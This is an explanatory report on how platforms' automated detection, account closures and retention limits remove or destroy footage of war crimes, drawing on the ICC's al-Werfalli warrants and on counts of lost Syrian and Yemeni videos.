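# How automated removal of harmful content destroys evidence, and how safeguards can keep the record

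## What it takes for a record to serve accountability

Online platforms use automated systems to find and take down violent, extremist and abusive material, sometimes before any user has seen it. Some of that material is evidence of serious crimes, such as footage of executions, airstrikes and chemical attacks posted by perpetrators, survivors and bystanders. If a platform then destroys its own copies, courts and investigators can lose facts recorded nowhere else. Companies that run AI systems can also lose the history of what their systems did when they delete records and block outputs.

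### The al-Werfalli case

On 15 August 2017 the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli. He was a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite Libyan unit that had been fighting in Benghazi. In the *Warrant of Arrest* (2017), three judges found reasonable grounds to believe that he had killed 33 people, or ordered others to kill them, in seven incidents between June 2016 and July 2017. Videos of all seven had appeared on social media. The last video shows 20 prisoners being executed, most of them in groups, after al-Werfalli reads out what he calls a decree.

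*And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (Irving, 2017) called this the first ICC warrant to rest largely on evidence from social media. That description is more accurate than the one in *How a Werfalli Execution Site Was Geolocated* (2017), where the open-source investigators of Bellingcat wrote that the warrant rested solely on such evidence. The judges also listed witness interviews, internal orders and reports by international organisations. Still, their account of the killings follows the footage almost shot by shot. Alexa Koenig, who directed the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, told BuzzFeed in 2018 that without the Facebook video "the case would fall apart."

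The court had the videos because its staff were already monitoring Libyan social media. Julian Nicholls, a senior trial lawyer at the ICC, told BuzzFeed that the court's analysts were doing so in real time by the time the footage surfaced. Human Rights Watch, in *Video Unavailable* (2020), described the case as unusual because investigators were documenting the alleged crimes as they happened and so could save the material. The video of the 20 executions disappeared from Facebook and YouTube months after the investigators found it. Bellingcat's researchers found other copies and posted them on their own YouTube channel with explanatory context, but those were taken down too.

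The case never reached trial. The judges issued a second warrant in July 2018, over the shooting of ten people outside a Benghazi mosque, but nobody handed al-Werfalli over. In March 2021, unknown attackers reportedly killed him in Benghazi. Prosecutors again relied partly on social media to establish his death, citing condolences and video statements on Facebook in the ICC's *Prosecution notification of the Death of Mahmoud Mustafa Busayf Al-Werfalli* (2022). The court ended the proceedings on 15 June 2022 (ICC, 2022).

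So no trial court weighed the seven videos. They met the standard for an arrest warrant, "reasonable grounds to believe", which is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a conviction requires. Irving had asked in 2017 whether judges would give online evidence less weight as the standard of proof rose, and this case leaves her question open.

The footage may still matter in someone else's trial. In August 2025 the court unsealed a 2020 warrant for Saif Suleiman Sneidel, whom prosecutors describe as a close associate of al-Werfalli. He allegedly took part in three executions in which 23 people died (ICC, 2025). The dates of these executions and the number of dead match three of the incidents on video.

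### Removal, deletion and metadata

Removal takes material out of public view or circulation, whether or not anyone keeps a copy. Deletion destroys the stored copies, so that nobody can recover the material. Viewers see the same error message in either case, and people often say that a platform has "deleted" a video when they know only that they can no longer watch it. The execution video was removed, but it is not publicly known whether Facebook or YouTube also deleted it. A YouTube spokesperson confirmed to BuzzFeed that the company preserves content after taking it down, and Human Rights Watch knew of a video that YouTube restored two years after removing it.

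A saved copy of a video may also lack its metadata, which is data about the video such as its uploader, time, place and device. The last video in the al-Werfalli warrant showed the killings and the uniforms, and included a spoken date, 17 July 2017. Its metadata showed that it was posted on 23 July, possibly from the Benghazi area.

Bellingcat's search for the execution site depended on both the video and knowing which account had posted it. The video shows mostly sand and scrub, with buildings in view for less than a second. The investigators looked at other videos from the same account and used a fence in one of them to find the site. Satellite images showed about fifteen dark stains there on 17 July that were absent on 11 and 14 July. Someone who had only a downloaded file, and didn't know which account it came from, could not have gone from that video to the others. Investigators on international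 inquiries told Human Rights Watch that, for this kind of reason, they needed data about the users who posted content as well as the content itself.

### Who needs records

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the Libyan case, al-Werfalli was the actor and the court was the forum. Each part of the relationship depends on facts that the forum can check for itself, since otherwise it has only the actor's own account. Here, a record is stored information that can later show what happened, who did it, or how a system produced a decision.

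Criminal courts are only one forum for accountability. According to Human Rights Watch, national prosecutors in Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden have used photos and videos from social media to help win at least ten convictions linked to war crimes in Iraq and Syria. UN investigators depend on the same material but cannot compel companies to hand it over. A person with knowledge of the UN's investigative body for Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that losing access to Facebook posts could halt some of the body's inquiries. Regulators are interested instead in how a company's systems decide what to remove, and in 2020 there was still little public information on the criteria that platforms applied.

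One airstrike shows how much journalists and victims can need the same file. In September 2015 the US-led coalition against Islamic State posted a YouTube video captioned as the destruction of a car-bomb factory near Mosul. Bassim Razzo, an Iraqi, watched it and recognised his own home and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. The coalition took the video down when the journalist Azmat Khan asked about the strike, but she and her colleague had already saved a copy. The evidence they gathered eventually led the coalition to offer Razzo compensation, which he refused as far too small. In this case the uploader, which was also the party accountable for the strike, removed the video itself, with no platform or algorithm involved.

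Researchers use footage in much the same way. Human Rights Watch matched landmarks in a video from a Houthi-linked channel to satellite images and established that American-made cluster bombs had been used in an inhabited part of Yemen. In June 2016, after this and other evidence, the US State Department suspended new deliveries of the weapon to Saudi Arabia. The video is also no longer online.

Victims have their own claim to the record, apart from any trial. UN principles on combating impunity, reproduced in AJAR's training material, base a duty to preserve archives on the right to know, with penalties for destroying them. That duty falls on states, but companies now hold much of the archive. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford calls private platforms the "de facto record-holders" of atrocity documentation.

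### Four conditions

A record can serve accountability only if it is made, kept, accessible to those who need it, and usable as evidence.

When a platform's automated filter blocks a video at upload, no public record of the video is created. Platforms screen uploads with classifiers, which are models that estimate how likely material is to belong to a category such as violent extremism. They also use perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for images or videos that look similar, to recognise copies of material they have already banned. A European police officer who investigates war crimes told Human Rights Watch that material people have seen almost always leaves a trace, because others mention it, and he then knows what to request. When a filter blocks the material first, he may have no case to pursue. The company may still have an automatic log of the attempted upload, but the officer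 would have to know that there was something to ask about.

A record must be kept long enough for investigators to request it. A company's retention period is how long it stores material before deleting it. Facebook told Human Rights Watch in August 2020 that legal limits on data retention allowed it to hold removed content only for a certain time, which varied with the type of abuse. Law enforcement could ask for longer. If no one has made such a request, a prosecutor who opens an inquiry after the retention period ends will find that the company has deleted the material. A preservation order, a binding demand that a company keep specified records it would otherwise delete, helps only if it arrives before those records are deleted.

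A company can keep a record safely and still be unable or unwilling to share it. In 2020, Human Rights Watch asked Twitter for copies of posts that the group had cited in its reports but that were no longer online. Twitter refused, saying that a US statute, the Stored Communications Act, barred it from giving users' content to anyone who could not obtain a warrant. Twitter was the custodian in this case, the body that holds records and decides who can have access to them.

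The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because a shocking video seems to need no other proof. The video behind al-Werfalli's second warrant would not have been enough on its own. It shows a man in camouflage shooting ten kneeling prisoners, but the camera mainly shows him from behind, and in the ICC's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018) the judges accepted that he could not be identified by his face. They relied on other evidence to identify him, including a public statement by a spokesman for the forces he fought with that al-Werfalli had admitted the killings. An independent institute had examined the footage and found no trace of forgery, and a witness confirmed the location. The first warrant is less reassuring because, as Irving pointed out, the judges did not indicate how anyone had verified the seven videos.

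Courts also want to see a file's chain of custody, the documented history of who held it and what they did to it between the day it was saved and the day it reaches court. For digital files, part of that history can be a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes completely if the file changes at all. Two European officers told Human Rights Watch that their system downloads the web page, timestamps it, computes the hash and adds a digital signature. If the file yields the same code five years later, nobody has altered it since. The hash cannot show that the scene was real, or that the video was intact before the officer found it. Establishing those facts takes the kind of corroboration that the second warrant had, and since 2020 investigators have had an international standard for online evidence, the Berkeley Protocol.

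### The case for removing quickly, and for deleting

Platforms have strong reasons to remove harmful content quickly. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, killing 51 people, governments pressed companies harder to take such material down at once. Facebook admitted that it had failed to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence during the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Footage of a killing can help the killers recruit, distress people who see it by accident and humiliate the victim's family each time somebody shares it. Human Rights Watch, which has pressed hard for preservation, accepts that companies are right to promptly remove content that could incite violence or otherwise harm people.

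Platforms can remove a video from public view without deleting it, and a copy in restricted storage can't recruit anyone. The main argument for destroying the stored copy too is privacy, which is a serious concern. Such files show the faces of victims and witnesses, and their metadata can identify the people who filmed. Many of the Syrians who posted videos of the war did so at great risk to themselves and their families, and a leak of their account details could put them in danger again. If a company keeps no data, it can't leak it or surrender it to a hostile government. *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article that Al Majalla reprinted, proposes keeping the data but limiting who may see it and on what terms. These limits would reduce the danger but not remove it, because they depend on the custodian's security and good faith.

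But justice is slow. The ICC is a court of last resort that steps in when national authorities cannot or will not act, so its investigators usually arrive long after the crime. Nicholls said of material that investigators were not watching at the time, "If it's gone by the time we start looking, then it's gone." National cases can be slow too. A Syrian rebel who took part in the execution of captured soldiers in May 2012 came under investigation in Sweden only in 2016, at first over his asylum application, and a video that *The New York Times* had published helped to convict him. In Libya, according to Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026), the ICC confirmed charges against a first suspect, Khaled Mohamed Ali El Hishri, only after 15 years of investigation. His trial over alleged crimes at a Tripoli prison between 2014 and 2020 is due to open in May 2027, according to AFP's *ICC trial of 'Angel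 of Death' Libya prison boss to start May 4* (2026). Few retention periods come anywhere near 15 years.

The same conflict arises for AI systems. People tell them private things and sometimes ask them for dangerous help, so companies have good reason to delete conversations and block outputs. But when a court, a regulator or an injured user asks much later what a system did, those conversations and outputs, along with the related logs, may be the only record.

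## How platforms detect, remove and finally delete material

The four conditions can fail at different stages of a platform's removal process. Suppose a resident of a besieged town films the minutes after an airstrike on a market and uploads the clip to a large platform. The clip shows bodies, rescuers and a fragment of the bomb. Software first compares it with material the platform has already banned, and then a classifier scores it. A human reviewer may also look at it. If the platform decides the clip breaks its rules, it removes the clip and sometimes closes the resident's account. The resident can appeal. If the appeal fails and no investigator asks for the clip in time, the platform deletes its copy. Companies differ in the order and detail of these steps, and they publish little about either.

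### Matching uploads against known material

Many platforms first compare material against a shared database of hashes maintained by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit whose members are technology companies. GIFCT accepts both cryptographic and perceptual hashes. PDQ, a common perceptual hash for images, reduces a picture to a small grey grid, measures the coarse pattern of light and dark, and writes that pattern as 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in roughly half of these bits, while a recompressed copy differs from its original in only a few. The platform treats two pictures as a match if the number of differing bits is below a set limit.

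Editing a video in any way gets it past filters that use cryptographic hashes. Perceptual hashes catch many edited copies, though a heavy crop or a large overlay can still defeat them. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2020 that any edit would get a video past hash filtering, but that is true only of cryptographic hashes.

The resident's own clip is new, so it matches nothing, but a clip the resident copied from the attackers' channel to show the world what they did may well match. Some platforms block matching uploads before anyone sees them. The platform may keep a log entry with the account, the time and the matching hash, and possibly the file. Twitter told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that it would not use content analysis to block uploads because the technology was not accurate enough. It used the analysis to decide which posts human reviewers should see first.

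### How one company's judgement spreads

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes in December 2016. By the end of 2025, GIFCT had 39 members, and more than twenty services had connected to its hash database or were doing so. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the procedure. Company A finds a video that it considers terrorist material. It adds the video's hash to the database with a label, such as "glorification" or "graphic violence", but shares neither the video nor any data about the user. When somebody later uploads a copy to company B, B computes its hash, finds A's entry and sends the video to a human reviewer, who applies B's own rules. Adding a hash does not trigger automatic action on another member's platform.

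That last rule protects documentation only if B has reviewers who look closely. Human Rights Watch expected small companies to remove matches automatically because they lack the staff to review each one. Even a careful reviewer at B sees A's label without the context in which A applied it. A's user may have posted the video with praise for the killers and B's user with the names of the dead, but the two files produce the same hash.

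Members can record whether they agree with a hash and its label. Most of this feedback was favourable, but it is a weak check because only about 2% of the hashes had any at the end of 2025.

The database held about 2.4 million hashes at that point, for about 408,000 distinct items, including 79,000 videos. That is nearly six hashes per item, probably in large part because altered copies need their own hashes. Videos of one killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounted for almost 120,000 hashes. Of the labels that described behaviour, 75.62% were for glorification of terrorist acts and 16.02% for graphic violence.

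The database originally covered only material from groups on the UN sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, so footage from the wars in Syria and Iraq was probably more likely to be matched than footage of abuses by government forces. Since 2019, members have also added attackers' own livestreams and recordings, which can be evidence against them, as in the al-Werfalli case.

A hash can outlast the video it was made from. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash, and GIFCT (2025) explained in its previous annual report that it stores no source material itself. When A's retention period ends, A deletes the original. It may then withdraw the hash, but GIFCT does not require it to. If the hash stays, other companies can keep using it to identify copies, even though A can no longer check its original judgement. GIFCT lists other reasons for withdrawing a hash, including a member's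 own review and new information about the content. A successful appeal by the uploader is not explicitly listed, though it could presumably prompt a review.

### Why documentation and glorification look alike

A classifier handles material that matches nothing. Engineers train it on videos that people have already labelled as violations or as acceptable. From these examples it picks up features that tend to go with a violation, such as weapons, blood, flags, gunfire or certain words in a caption. For a new video it produces a score. A platform might remove everything above 0.95 automatically, send scores between 0.6 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. (These thresholds are invented. Platforms rarely publish the real ones.)

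The resident's clip and a propaganda film about the same strike both show bodies, blood and explosions, but they differ in who posted them and why. Juniper Downs, YouTube's director of public policy, acknowledged the problem in 2017 in The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities*. A clip of a terrorist attack may be news when a journalist uploads it, Downs said, but "glorification of violence if uploaded in a different context by a different user." A classifier that examines only the file must give identical files the same score, however well it is trained.

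A platform can have its classifier also examine the caption, the language and the account's history. This helps with a newspaper's verified account, but it may help less with a local media group in a war zone, whose account has few followers and contains almost nothing but violence. Text can also mislead a filter. In April 2022 Facebook temporarily blocked hashtags that people were using to document the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Meta attributed the block to its automatic scans for violent content.

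An overall error rate can hide how much documentation a platform removes. A platform might have 50,000 videos that glorify violence and 10,000 that document it (all numbers here are invented). Its classifier removes 95% of the first group, which is 47,500 videos, and 40% of the second, which is 4,000. Those 4,000 are about 7.8% of the 51,500 videos removed, so the company can truthfully report that more than 92% of its removals were correct, even though it has removed 40% of the documentation from public view.

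The two percentages have different denominators, and only the wrongful share of removals depends on how much propaganda there is. If there were 500,000 glorifying videos instead of 50,000, the same classifier would still remove 4,000 documentary videos, but they would make up only about 0.8% of removals. Some companies use an even larger denominator. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta put wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025 at under 0.1% of all content. If the invented platform also hosted ten million holiday videos and recipes, its 4,000 errors would be 0.04% of all content.

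The example also understates the loss of evidence, because it counts only the 4,000 documentary videos. Some of the 47,500 glorifying videos are evidence too. If a commander films an execution and posts it with pride, the video breaks the platform's rules, so even a perfect classifier would remove it. Greater accuracy can therefore save the resident's clip, but preserving the commander's video requires a stored copy.

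### Human review and the scale of automation

Until early 2020, YouTube said that when its systems flagged a video as terrorist or violent extremist, a person reviewed it before the company removed it. On 16 March 2020, with its reviewers affected by the pandemic, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some content without human review. The company called the change temporary.

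YouTube's figures for January to March 2020, which Human Rights Watch collected, mostly predate that change. YouTube removed 6,111,008 videos in those three months. Automated systems had flagged 93.4% of them, and about half of those had no views when YouTube took them down. A reviewer could still check an automatically flagged video before YouTube removed it, but the volume already limited how long anyone could spend on each one.

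Automation has since increased. YouTube removed around 12.14 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, and automated systems had flagged 11.89 million of them (98%), according to The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*. About 38% had no views, a lower share than in 2020. Google's *Transparency Center* lists more than 20.7 million removals for the second half of 2025.

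TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos that users had published between April and June 2026, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. Automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, and TikTok took down 92.7% of the removed videos within 24 hours of posting. An investigator who checks an account once a day would miss many of them. TikTok also reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals, roughly 3% of the quarter's removals. This share leaves out mistaken removals that nobody appealed, so it is not an error rate.

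Most of these removals are unrelated to war. In an earlier quarter, apparently the last of 2024, Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* recorded about 9.5 million removed videos, more than half of them for child safety. Another 839,236 were removed as "violent or graphic" and 328,021 for "promotion of violence and violent extremism". War footage would mostly fall into these two categories, which together account for about 12% of the total. Google also breaks down removals by the source of the flag, the number of views and the country of upload. It does not report how many removed videos were documentation, or how many it still stores.

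Outsiders can't easily check such numbers. Since September 2023 the EU has required large platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. When a platform removes a video, the statement can remain as a record of the removal and its grounds. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353.12 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. They found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's was the worst. Comparisons over time also need care, because Google has had to correct the count of YouTube removals for at least one quarter after including legal removals among those made under its own rules.

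Platforms changed their moderation policies in different ways in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, and that it would wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones. This change does little to keep footage of armed groups online, because such footage can fall under the terrorism rules. X left the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2025 to focus on its own safety work, while TikTok, Snap and the AI company Anthropic were among seven new members.

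By June 2026, YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them in a crackdown on mass-produced AI video. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported complaints from people who make their own videos but never appear on camera. People who film a war from inside it often stay off camera too, for their own safety. If a platform treated a missing face as a sign of AI spam, it could remove their channels.

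Platforms can also flag or remove older uploads. In November 2026, a security channel received a warning over a video that had been online for six years, according to TechSpot's *YouTube flagged a six-year-old video as spam for linking to Firefox's homepage* (2026). A platform that scans older uploads with a new classifier can remove footage that passed earlier checks.

### Account suspension and appeals

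When a platform removes the resident's clip, the public page disappears, along with its comments and view count, but the platform normally still holds the file, its metadata and some log of the decision. Closing the account removes far more. When YouTube terminates a channel, it removes every video on it, including those nobody has flagged. It terminates a channel after three strikes in 90 days, after a single case of severe abuse, or if it finds that the whole channel exists to break the rules.

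Suppose a local media group has posted 3,000 videos over four years, and YouTube removes its channel because three recent ones broke the rules. The other 2,997 are lost too, including videos of protests, speeches and interviews. YouTube doesn't need to judge each video because the penalty is for the account holder's conduct. But investigators lose an archive whose value lies partly in the connections between videos, as in Bellingcat's search for the al-Werfalli execution site.

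Strike rules are especially risky for people who document a war, because they post so much violent footage. Suppose a platform wrongly gives a strike to 2% of such videos, and its errors are independent. A witness who posts three videos in 90 days has an 8 in a million chance (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02) of collecting three strikes. For a group that posts 100 videos in the same period, the chance of at least three is about 32%. Warnings and successful appeals would lower that figure, but errors tend to cluster when footage is similar, which could raise it for groups that film the same kind of scene every day.

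In the summer of 2017, YouTube introduced a system for detecting extremist and disturbing videos, and almost overnight it shut down the channels of some 900 groups and individuals documenting the war in Syria, The Intercept reported. One was the Idlib Media Center, among the few groups producing videos from the last rebel-controlled province. "Three years of documentation, just gone, in a moment," said Obayda Abo-Al Bara, a manager there.

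Account closures usually remove far more videos than individual decisions do. In the quarter when YouTube removed about 9.5 million videos individually, it also terminated 4,822,176 channels, which removed another 54,199,703 videos, nearly six times as many. Spam accounted for 87% of the channels, so the total is a poor guide to how much war footage was removed. But YouTube closed 46,777 channels for promoting violence and violent extremism and 12,487 for violent or graphic content, and Google does not say how many videos those channels held. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns* put the number of channels terminated in all of 2025 at roughly 12 million.

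YouTube emails a creator whose video it has removed and offers an appeal, except when it acted on privacy grounds, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. The uploader has to be alive, free and online to appeal. Other people have less standing to challenge a removal. When an Amnesty International analyst asked YouTube to restore a video that reportedly showed an extrajudicial killing in Nigeria, the company told him it wasn't possible. A spokesperson told The Intercept that in such a case YouTube had to respect the original poster's wishes, even if a human rights group believed the video was evidence of a war crime.

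Appeals seem to recover little of what platforms remove. Facebook removed 6.3 million items as "terrorist propaganda" in the first quarter of 2020, and users appealed 180,100 of those decisions, or about 3%. Facebook restored 22,900 pieces after an appeal and another 199,200, nearly nine times as many, that nobody had appealed. So it found most of the mistakes it corrected in some other way, perhaps through its own checks. The pattern was the reverse for graphic violence, where Facebook restored 119,500 pieces on appeal and only 1,500 without one.

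### The retention period and deletion

A platform can reinstate a video only if it still has a copy, so every successful appeal shows that the platform kept the video for some time after removing it. It is much harder to find out how long platforms keep removed content. In 2020, Facebook said it preserved material for 90 days after a valid request, pending formal legal process, but Human Rights Watch knew of removed content that the company had kept for much longer. The group could not establish whether platforms ever deleted removed content. GIFCT has since reported that its members set different retention periods and, to comply with privacy law, no longer hold the original once the period has expired.

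Platforms can still hold useful data for a time after an account is deleted. In the Swedish case against the Syrian rebel who helped to execute captured soldiers, the defendant said the prisoners had been sentenced to death after a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, subpoenaed Facebook for data from the rebel group's deleted account and YouTube for the exact times at which videos of the battle were uploaded. He used this data to establish that the killings took place no more than 48 hours after the group announced its attack.

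Deletion erases the file and often the data about its uploader. A hash may remain, perhaps with a log entry and a count in a quarterly total, but a court could not use these to see what the resident filmed.

The value of a retention period depends on how soon investigators ask for the material. In a simple model, the delay between removal and request is exponentially distributed with an average of three years, so short delays are the most common but a few are very long. If the platform keeps material for T years, the chance that it still holds an item when the request arrives is 1 − exp(−T/3). The last column of the table applies this formula to the 4,000 documentary videos from the earlier example, assuming that someone eventually requests every one.

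| Retention period | Chance that the platform still holds the item | Documentary videos still held, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 8% | about 320 |
| 1 year | 28% | about 1,130 |
| 3 years | 63% | about 2,530 |
| 10 years | 96% | about 3,860 |

A platform that keeps material for three years, the average delay, still loses more than a third of it. To have a 90% chance of holding an item, the platform would need to keep it for almost seven years.

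The model probably overstates how much short retention periods save, because it assumes that requests are most frequent right after removal. War crimes investigations often start much later. If no request comes in the first year and the delay after that averages two years, the overall average is still three years and a three-year retention period still saves 63%, but periods of 90 days and one year save nothing. If the average delay is 15 years, about as long as the ICC's Libya investigation took to reach its first confirmed charges, then under the original formula a 90-day period saves less than 2% and a ten-year period only 49%.

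## How much atrocity evidence has disappeared

Platforms don't publish how much atrocity evidence they remove, so the counts come from outsiders who kept lists of links to it and later checked which ones still worked.

### Counts of dead links

In April 2020, Human Rights Watch checked the links in its own publications to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts that supported allegations of abuse. Its reports had linked to at least 5,396 such posts between January 2007 and February 2020, and at least 619 of the links no longer worked. The sample is small, but a researcher had found every post in it useful enough to cite.

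Mnemonic, the nonprofit behind the Syrian Archive and the Yemeni Archive, counts missing posts on a much larger scale. Its staff look for accounts that post human rights material and copy the posts to its own servers. According to a Taipei Times (2020) article on the Syrian collection, a script checks every month whether each original is still online. The table compares Mnemonic's results for June 2020 with the Human Rights Watch count.

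| Collection | Items checked | Offline | Share offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11.5% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 20.7% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 11.7% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 13.8% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8.2% |

In both wars, a larger share of YouTube videos than of tweets had gone offline, which may be partly because YouTube closes whole channels. But ordinary videos also disappear when people delete them or close their accounts, and none of these counts includes a comparison group of unrelated videos of the same age. It is therefore hard to say how much of the Syrian Archive's 21% exceeds normal turnover.

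The Syrian losses grew quickly. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing in 2019 for the Syrian Archive and two digital rights groups, reported that at least 206,077 YouTube videos were unavailable by May of that year, including 381 that showed airstrikes on hospitals or medical facilities. By June 2020 the number had passed 350,000. Taipei Times reported that Jeff Deutch of the Syrian Archive said the rate of takedowns had "roughly doubled" since the start of 2020, from 13% to 20%, though that is an increase of only about half. If the percentages are shares of the archive's YouTube collection, which fits the June total, then roughly 120,000 more videos went offline in about five months. YouTube started removing some videos without human review during that time, but two figures aren't enough to tell how much of the rise came from that change.

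By March 2021, almost a quarter of Mnemonic's Syrian collection had disappeared from YouTube, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. This appears to be the latest figure Mnemonic has made public. The collection has since grown to more than seven million records, according to SBS's *Saving history*, so the percentage may no longer apply.

### What the counts leave out

A dead link doesn't show who removed the post. Human Rights Watch tried many times to load missing content, but most of the error messages, such as "Video unavailable" or a request to try again later, didn't help answer that question. A platform may have removed the post, or the uploader may have deleted it or made it private. Someone who has fled a war has good reason to do that if relatives are still there. Al Jaloud and colleagues attributed the loss of particular videos to content moderation, including one titled as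 the first moment of the bombing of a large hall in Sana'a in October 2016. They may well be right, but a script that only tests links can't establish the cause.

The lists also contain only what somebody had already found. If a filter blocks a video at upload, no archive can save or count it. In an invented example, people try to post 1,000 videos of a war, and filters stop or remove 300 before any archive saves them. An archive saves the other 700, and 147 of those (21%) later go offline. The archive correctly reports a loss of 21%, but 447 of the 1,000 videos, nearly 45%, are out of public view.

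For the videos on its list, however, an archive's count overstates the loss. The Syrian Archive could count a video as missing from YouTube only because it had saved the video first, so all 361,061 missing videos should have survived on its servers. The public could no longer watch them on YouTube, and investigators could no longer see the page, the comments or the rest of the channel. But people who cite the 21% as a measure of destroyed evidence are misreading it.

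Losing a fifth of the videos can mean losing fewer than a fifth of the events, because several videos may show the same event. Human Rights Watch reported that Mnemonic's database of chemical attacks in Syria held 861 videos of 212 attacks, or about four per attack. If each video had a 21% chance of going offline, independently of the others, an attack with four videos would lose all of them only about once in 500 cases. If all four were on one channel and YouTube closed it, they would disappear together, so the chance of losing them all could be close to 21%. Perceptual hashing can similarly cause copies of the same video to be removed together. The risk lies between these figures and is highest for attacks that only one person filmed.

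### Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza

There seems to be no count for the more recent wars as careful as those for Syria and Yemen. For Ukraine, the best-known number comes from YouTube, which said it had removed more than 15,000 videos related to the war in ten days in March 2022, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. That total could include propaganda, scams and false reports as well as evidence. In the BBC's *Are tech companies removing evidence of war crimes?*, Belkis Wille, a senior conflict researcher at Human Rights Watch, said that "no-one has a very good picture of where all this content is."

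The Syrian Archive's staff had noticed takedowns affecting Sudan by 2020, but apparently no one has published a total. Much of the footage at risk comes from the perpetrators' side. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. The Centre for Information Resilience's *El Fasher A Timeline of Violence Following the RSF Takeover* (2026) reports that in the following days, some accounts linked to the RSF portrayed the city as calm while others glorified violence against civilians. Like the al-Werfalli videos, posts that glorify violence may be evidence against the people who made them. The centre left links to graphic footage out of the report but offered to share them on request.

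Lawfare cited a Human Rights Watch count of 1,050 restrictions or removals on Instagram and Facebook in the first 30 days of the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The count includes limits short of removal, and it covers content about the conflict in general, not just footage. Mnemonic's Gaza team responded by saving what it could, archiving more than 25,000 records a day, according to New Lines Magazine's *Preserving the Ephemera of War*.

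The clearest single loss in the Palestinian record resulted from US sanctions rather than a filter. In early October 2025 YouTube closed the channels of Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, three Palestinian human rights groups that the US government had sanctioned a month earlier over their work with the International Criminal Court. YouTube confirmed that it had acted because of the sanctions, although Al-Haq received a message saying that its content broke YouTube's guidelines. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 lost videos, including an analysis of the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh and the testimony of Palestinians who described torture by Israeli forces.

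Some of the 700 videos survive on Facebook, on Vimeo or in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of web pages. Many others appear to be no longer online, although the groups may still have their own files. Many of the public copies are also at risk because they are on services run by American companies, which must obey the same sanctions. Al-Haq said it would look for hosts outside the United States.

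Governments also ask platforms directly to remove material. *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in 2026 Israel asked Meta to remove posts about its war with Iran, including depictions of Iranian missile impacts. Meta complied with some requests, but the documents do not make clear on what grounds. A government may have security reasons to keep such footage from its enemy, but the footage could also help show whether Iran had struck civilian areas unlawfully. Israel may therefore also lose evidence of attacks on its own people.

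### Five cases

In 2017, YouTube closed the channels of some 900 Syrian groups and individuals, which also affected archives. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, backed by more than 30 governments, collected war videos from many channels and found that some had disappeared, The Intercept reported. YouTube also removed material from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from airstrikes. YouTube staff later restored some of the videos, which software had wrongly flagged, according to ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*. Hadi al-Khatib, a founder of the Syrian Archive, said in Columbia Journalism Review that hundreds of thousands of videos remained unavailable.

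One of the channels belonged to Al Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist. Islamic State had executed him three years earlier for documenting the war, so he could not appeal, and YouTube did not restore his channel (Osseiran, 2021, *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war*). After the 2017 closures, YouTube restored some material and archives kept copies of some of the rest, but nobody has published a list of what is missing from both.

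An airstrike on the Sabr Valley in northern Yemen killed at least 55 civilians on 18 June 2015, according to Amnesty International. Four years later Nick Waters, an investigator at Bellingcat, found a high-definition video of the strike on YouTube that was much clearer than any he had seen. It showed the bomb falling, the bodies of children he recognised from photographs taken elsewhere, and enough of the landscape to establish the location. Waters sent the link to a colleague, who watched the video. The next day the video, which had been online for several years, was no longer available.

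Waters wondered whether their viewing had triggered an algorithm. According to Human Rights Watch, an acquaintance asked YouTube on his behalf but could tell him only that the removal was not completely random. YouTube did not give him a copy of the video. In 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive had one. He had lost access to the video for months, and the evidence survived only because an archive had saved it before he saw it.

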